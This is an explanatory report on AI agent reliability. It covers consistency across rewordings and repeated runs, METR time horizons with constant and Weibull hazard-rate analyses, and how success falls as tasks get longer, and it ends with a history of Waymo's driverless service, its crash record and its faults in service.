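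Later models are much better at school mathematics, but wording can still affect their answers to harder problems. In an example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered a multiple-choice question about complex numbers. On seven rewordings with the same meaning, it chose the right answer twice and the same wrong answer three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. It was entirely consistent on an easy problem about dividing a number in a given ratio. To be sure that wording causes such differences, researchers also need to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

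People often explain what they want over several messages, adding details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so it came mainly from spreading the instructions over several turns, not from splitting the text.

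The researchers also repeated each conversation to see whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They measured ability by a model's score on its better runs, and unreliability by the gap between its better and worse runs. Ability fell modestly, while the gap more than doubled. Models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the information, then held on to the assumptions they had made. The simulated user didn't correct the model when this happened, but a real user might, so the loss could be smaller in ordinary conversation. The results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

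*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, has 544 questions that most people would find easy, written in families of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each task is a single question that the model answers without tools, so the results don't depend on a scaffold.

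The best five of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual models between 80.5% and 92.4%. Yet all five got at least one attempt right in every family.

A fall of this size can happen without any special sensitivity to wording. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The measure is useful because it shows how a small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right. Weaker models did far worse, and for one the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80.1 percentage points.

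Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with those questions than with text and symbols. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check its arithmetic, but if it has misread the picture, it may still be working from the wrong letters.

The exam shows that strong models still make elementary mistakes, and that they make them irregularly. Its figures don't measure how often an ordinary user will encounter such mistakes, because the researchers wanted failures that would surprise people and accepted an initial question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

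### Whether the gap is closing

The answer depends partly on what people mean by the gap. Suppose one agent solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 every time, and its successor solves the same 80. Pass^5 rises from 50% to 80%, and users get dependable help with 30 more tasks, but outcome consistency is perfect for both agents. The small gains that Rabanser and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a large increase in the number of tasks that people can safely hand over.

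When an agent's successes are scattered at random, better accuracy raises both pass^5 and outcome consistency. If its success rate on every task rises from 50% to 80%, its pass^5 rises from 3% to 33% and its outcome consistency from 0 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency even in recent models, which shows that the agents still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at many individual tasks, unlike the agent that always solves the same 80 tasks.

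In November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reported that frontier models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but didn't say how much. The way the researchers chose the questions would make newer models look better. They wrote the initial questions in May and June 2026 and filtered them using the mistakes of models available then, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A later model with different weaknesses would do better on that set even if it made as many elementary mistakes overall. Google has invited the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong, which would reduce this advantage if the researchers keep replacing old questions.

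The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently seems so far to be narrowing fastest on easy or highly structured tasks. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap is only 7.6 points for the best model, although it averages about 14 points for the top five. Rabanser and colleagues found more improvement on τ-bench than on GAIA. In results from October 2026, Sediqin and colleagues still found a great deal of variation on long professional tasks. One would expect this pattern if every model succeeds only some of the time on tasks near the limit of its ability. A better model then becomes dependable on those tasks but is erratic on harder ones. People who give the new model the same work as before will see reliability improve, while those who use it for the hardest work it can manage may see little change.

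No one has yet tracked that pattern across several generations of models on one large, fixed set of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues come closest, but they used only two benchmarks, and the newest models they tested came out in mid-2026.

### Variation that does no harm

Two runs can differ in ways that don't affect the result. In Yagubyan's experiment, differences in how agents phrased search queries and formatted dates had no clear relation to success, but differences in which tools they used, and in what order, were related to it. When a model used similar tool sequences each time it repeated a task, it was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the sequences were less similar. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which automatically counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool. The agents' closing messages were identical less than 5% of the time, so a test for exact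 wording would reject a lot of good work.

In Mehta's experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the least similar patches of the four models from one run to the next, with an average similarity of 0.13. It also solved the most tasks, with a success rate of 65%, and all five of its runs passed on 27 of the 50 tasks. Different patches can all pass because there is often more than one correct way to fix a bug. Gemini's patches were the most similar, at 0.42, but it solved fewer tasks than Claude.

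Varying the approach can also help an agent get past an obstacle that would block a fixed plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that this is why deterministic decoding sometimes made agents less reliable. If a button has moved, an agent that always clicks in the same place will fail every time, while one that varies its actions may find the button.

Whether harmless variation is acceptable depends on who has to deal with it. A programmer can accept any patch that passes good tests. An auditor who has to explain why a bank's agent handled two identical applications differently may need both the steps and the decision to match.

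## How success falls as tasks get longer

Yagubyan's office tasks took about three tool calls on average. A task that takes 100 calls gives an agent many more chances to go wrong. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the agent completes an n-step task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes only 37% of 100-step tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
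|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's failure rate per step to a tenth lets it handle tasks ten times as long with about the same success rate. An improvement that looks small on a single-step test can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

### Whether errors must compound

The product rule assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 99%. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% the rule predicts, and 50% of 400-step tasks, instead of 2%. The rule also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true if the agent can notice and repair the mistake.

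Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the same formula to argue that errors in language models must grow exponentially. If each token has a fixed chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and no later token can bring it back, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n.

Long correct answers don't refute the argument by themselves, because e could be very small. A model that is right 70% of the time after 10,000 tokens of working would need an e of about 1 in 28,000. The weaker premise is that a model can't recover from a wrong token. A reasoning model can write down a wrong sum, check it and correct it, and an agent that calls a tool incorrectly usually gets an error message.

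Even imperfect recovery makes a large difference. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Having several models vote on each step can also lower the rate of lasting errors. But success still falls exponentially with task length unless that rate drops as the task goes on. Some errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, also can't be repaired.

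LeCun's formula is therefore a correct description of one kind of process, and whether language models follow it is a question for experiments.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known data on task length come from METR, whose tests consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. To find out how long most of the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their success rates:

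S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, S(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon, T50, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR gets the 80% horizon, T80, from the same curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from professionals who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel.

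In METR's original study, published in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both kinds of horizon had been doubling about every seven months across successive models. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

The gap between the two horizons can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. A user who can accept one failure in five, rather than one in two, would have to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

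The estimates became less certain as agents improved. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

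### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

People who want to delegate work to an agent usually need it to succeed far more than 50% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, so researchers have tried to calculate one from the curve of success rate against task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible shape. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of a task, counted in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate,

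S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The horizon for any other success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). That makes T80 about a third of T50, T90 about a seventh, T99 about a seventieth and T99.9 about a seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's 15.

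Ord fitted this curve to METR's data for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't compare the two fits statistically. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Human results looked different. People in METR's study succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would put their success rate on 12-hour tasks at only 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) People may have been better than agents at fixing mistakes. Ord points out that the result could also come from pooling people of different ability, since weaker people would account for most of the failures on short tasks and stronger people for most of the successes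 on long tasks.

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in a blog post called *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. It adds a number k, called the shape:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.6, it falls by about 24% each time the agent gets twice as far into the task. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, which predicts 22% success on 12-hour tasks, in line with METR's data.

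In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that k had changed little as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every point in a task, but their rates fell during the task in much the same way as older models' rates did.

Compared with a constant hazard rate and the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. The table shows what each curve implies for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column uses METR's formula with a slope β of 1, which makes T80 a quarter of T50, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

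| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h |
| 90% horizon | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 s | 10 min |
| 99.9% horizon | 83 s | 1 s | 58 s |
| Success on a one-hour task | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

All three curves agree exactly at 16 hours. The task lengths they predict differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, although in one case the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

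The 99% horizon also depends heavily on k. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. With k = 0.9, the imaginary agent's 99% horizon is almost nine minutes instead of 50 seconds. Estimates of k for a single model are also noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value because its 80% horizon was so short relative to its 50% horizon. Its estimated k was instead similar to those of other agents, and he couldn't explain why.

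Some of these figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula is only an extrapolation below the range of the data. With the human value of k, a person with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds. METR has no tasks that short, and a person who sometimes fails at two days of programming doesn't therefore fail 1% of the time at something that takes half a second.

### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

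A curve with k below 1 suggests that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls as it works, perhaps because the first steps show whether it has understood the task. But METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so the curve can't establish this.

Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's overall success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks, with almost all of the eight-hour successes coming from tasks with the 16-hour half-life. Applying the hazard rate implied by the one-hour result to all tasks would predict only 8% success at eight hours. The overall hazard rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

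Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. With a different mixture, the same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rate rises. More data with one result per task wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

If the risk of failure really falls during a task, an operator has good reason to let an agent continue once it is halfway through. If the pattern comes from differences between tasks, the operator would gain more by learning which tasks the agent finds easy and giving it those.

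Comparing repeated runs of a short task with a single run of a longer one helps show how risk changes during a task. If the hazard rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing one two-hour task of the same difficulty. If most of the risk comes early, doing the short task twice is riskier, because the agent has to get through the risky early part both times. If risk rises during the task, the single two-hour task is riskier.

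Zhao turns this into a test by taking the probability that two runs of a task both succeed (pass^2) and finding how much longer a task would have to be for a single run to have the same chance of success. If the longer task is twice the length of the original, that indicates a constant hazard rate. A ratio above 2 indicates that the hazard rate is falling, and a ratio below 2 indicates that it is rising.

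When Zhao applied the test to the individual runs in two sets of METR data, no model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 2, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older set, the intervals for all five of the strongest models were entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which points towards a rising hazard rate. The evidence from the newer set was weaker. With the same restriction on launch times, three of the five strong models with enough data had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strong models did.

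The test depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. Runs of the same task have to be independent, because any shared cause of success or failure makes their results match more often, which makes the hazard rate appear to rise. The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length. The conclusion that risk rises also depends on METR's formula correctly describing the overall curve.

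Even if all of that is true, the ratio describes what happens during a task only if a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour one. METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Long tasks may be harder per minute than short ones, which would produce the same ratio even if the agent's risk of failing did not change as it worked. Zhao suggests building tasks in several nested lengths and running each version repeatedly.

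Other analyses that Zhao cites confirm that tasks of similar length differ widely. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. It was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. Agents can therefore succeed repeatedly on longer tasks than the simple product rule would suggest.

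### Experiments that change the number of steps

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building artificial tasks and changing only the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for the running total of their numbers. The models had the plan and all the information they needed, so a failure meant they had carried out the plan incorrectly.

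Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, so the product rule with a fixed p would have overestimated the success rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The model made more new errors when more of its earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the earlier answers were all correct, which the researchers attributed to the length of the text. The inserted errors still affected larger models but had little effect on reasoning models.

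The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. With natural errors, the same pattern could arise because some conversations are harder from the start. However, adding numbers from a list resembles only a small part of office work. The model also had no tool to check its total, whereas a programming agent can run its code and see whether it fails.

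Hägele and colleagues studied a different effect of length in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same questions and tasks many times and divided the errors into bias and variance. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, the error is all bias. If its wrong answers differ from run to run, much of the error is variance. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

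Across the tasks and models tested, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. The rise with length suggests that failures on long tasks will be harder to predict from earlier failures, but that repeating a task and comparing the results will expose more of them.

Length and difficulty are hard to separate in this experiment, because models reason for longer when a question is hard. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found higher incoherence in the longer ones. But a model may also write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the length didn't cause the incoherence. Incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more dependable.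 If total error falls from 20 points to 8 and the variance part falls from 10 to 6, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of increasing length. The tasks were keeping account balances, following a variable through a list of assignments, applying a series of edits to a string, and following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one.

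On the chain task, seven of the nine models completed every chain with two links, but none of those seven completed more than a third of the chains with 16. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, completed 100% of chains with four links, 87% with eight and 13% with 16, so a test that stopped at four links would not have shown the decline.

Mittal concludes that success follows the product rule, but these figures don't fit it. If Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-link chains, the rule would predict about 75% for 16 links. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each result probably comes from about 15 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the 13% figure would then be about 4% to 38%, well below the predicted 75%, so chance alone doesn't explain the drop.

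Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and calls this a rising hazard rate. But an agent that gets one account balance wrong will usually report wrong balances afterwards, even if it does every later sum correctly, so the fall could reflect earlier mistakes being carried forward. Measuring the hazard rate would require counting only the runs with no error so far.

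Mittal also compared different ways of presenting the same operations, and success fell faster with the number of steps when the agent saw a shortened history. Developers who cut old messages to save money may therefore make their agents less reliable. The result doesn't show that long histories are harmless, though, because the shortened ones may have lost information the agent needed.

Mittal's estimates for real benchmarks contain an error. The paper gives an average success rate of 61% per step and predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks, but the product rule gives 0.61^8, or about 2%. The prediction of 24% for 100 steps is wrong by a far larger factor. The models tested are also old and mostly weak, and the commercial ones include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study is reasonable evidence that success on short chains can be a poor guide to success on longer ones, but it doesn't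 establish how current agents' success falls as tasks get longer.

### What fast growth at 50% implies for 99%

METR published new measurements in November 2026, using tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, roughly half the original estimate. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

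Results were weaker where success depended on judgment. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The difference is likely due to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the result.

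METR's ordinary tasks also differ from everyday work in ways that affect how well an agent can recover from mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of these differences. The tasks don't involve other agents, few of them require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake does serious damage. An agent that can try something, see it fail and try again will look better on such tasks than on work where it must succeed on the first attempt.

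Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than METR's chart implies, and slower growth at 80% success. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a 46% success rate in October 2026 for the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours. Those tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, but the comparison shows that a horizon for one kind of work can't simply be applied to another.

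For tasks like METR's, fast growth in the 50% horizon is still informative about horizons at higher success rates. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, the horizons at every success rate double at the same rate. The original study found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, and Hamilton's k changed little over the years. Both results support the assumption that the shape stays the same, but neither tests it at 99%.

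Under that assumption, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but starts from a much lower level. If the hazard rate is constant, the imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would need to raise it to 69 hours to do one-hour tasks with 99% success. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about eight months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 1,160 hours, which would take about 22 months.

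The same calculation bears on Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. If the hazard rate is constant and an agent already does a task of fixed length well, each doubling of the horizon halves its failure rate on that task. Each additional nine then takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. With k = 0.6, each doubling cuts the failure rate by only a third, and a nine takes about 20 months. In both cases, later nines take as long as earlier ones if horizons keep doubling at the same rate, but the research and computing needed to sustain that rate could grow.

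All of these curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. But some failures have little to do with length. The agent may misread an ambiguous request at the start, or the grading program may reject a correct answer. Suppose such problems ruin 2% of tasks of every length, and the agent otherwise has a constant hazard rate. They would shorten its measured 50% horizon by only 3%, far too little to notice in METR's data. But its success rate could never exceed 98%, so it would have no 99% horizon, however quickly its 50% horizon grew.

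## Self-driving cars from first demonstrations to public service

Self-driving cars have the longest record of a learned system moving from demonstration to public service. In 1995 researchers showed cars steering themselves along highways for hundreds of miles. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had to take its cars off the freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

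### Twenty-five years to an empty driver's seat

In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States with a computer steering for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the distance, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The same year, Ernst Dickmanns's team drove a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark, with computers controlling both steering and speed about 95% of the way. The average stretch without human help was 9 kilometres, but the longest was 158, and a film of that stretch would have made the system look nearly finished.

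DARPA, the US military's research agency, then offered prizes for vehicles with nobody inside. In 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and in 2007 six finished a course with traffic in a mock town. These races were better evidence than a selected video because the teams had to succeed on a fixed day in front of judges.

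Google's self-driving car project began in 2009 with ten Californian routes of about 100 miles each, which a car had to complete without its safety driver taking over. The team could try a route again after a failure, so the goal measured something like pass@k. The team had completed all ten routes by late 2010, but dependable service took another decade. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of the project's cars. Google turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and selected Phoenix residents began taking rides with a safety driver in 2017. In 2018 California gave Waymo a permit to test cars with no driver (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*).

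Waymo's driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Growth was slow at first. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, records a total of 7.14 million miles by the end of that October. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million.

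Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the whole service has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week.

### Maps, sensors, limits and human help

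Much of the work in the intervening years went into handling rare situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Darkness hampers cameras but not lidar, and radar works well in fog, so one sensor can detect what another misses. As with the voting programs described earlier, the benefit depends on the sensors failing independently, but heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together.

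Waymo also makes a detailed map of an area before offering rides there. The map gives the software the expected positions of lanes and traffic lights, so its main task is to track what moves. But a map made last month doesn't show that a lane closed this morning, so the car still has to recognise the traffic cones that mark the closure.

Developers use simulation to test software on events they can't stage on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The exercise covered only crashes people had already had, so it couldn't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

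The most effective measure was probably to limit the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself. Waymo opened one city at a time and started in places with almost no snow. It didn't offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). California law requires companies to get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they enlarge the area where their cars drive, according to the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2026). These limits let Waymo sell a useful service long before its cars could drive everywhere, but unusual events can still happen within the permitted area.

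When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can stop and send a question to a remote worker, who advises the software but doesn't normally steer. This works well if only a few cars need help at once, but a single event can cause hundreds of failures at the same time and overwhelm the staff. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 137,000 customers in San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many stopped and requested help, GSMinfo reports, and the remote staff couldn't keep up. Cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

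### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers all 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The table's intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
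|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They didn't adjust the other two outcomes this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues,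 used essentially the same method on the first 56.7 million miles.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study is an important check on its figures. IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco the rate was 35% lower.

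One criticism is that driverless cars often have nobody inside who could be hurt. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies and found a reported injury in 28%, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction in injuries, but they must still explain some of it.

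The baseline also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo cites comes closer by comparing Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 90% below the claims for those vehicles. Waymo can't yet adjust its main comparison for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

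Much of the remaining risk seems to come from other drivers. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human baseline, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires even if nobody dies, so Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. There is strong evidence that its cars cause less injury than human drivers on the city streets they serve, but the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles.

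### Faults that appeared only in service

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here it made her injuries worse. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost its permits both to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

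Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been harmless until a release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly calculated that they were in its way.

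The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus came on 22 September. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October based on one media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. Waymo later linked the fault to 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, slightly more than the total distance Waymo had announced in early 2023. Uncited cases would make the true rate higher, but a small test fleet could still have missed the fault for months.

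Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fix was sufficient. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

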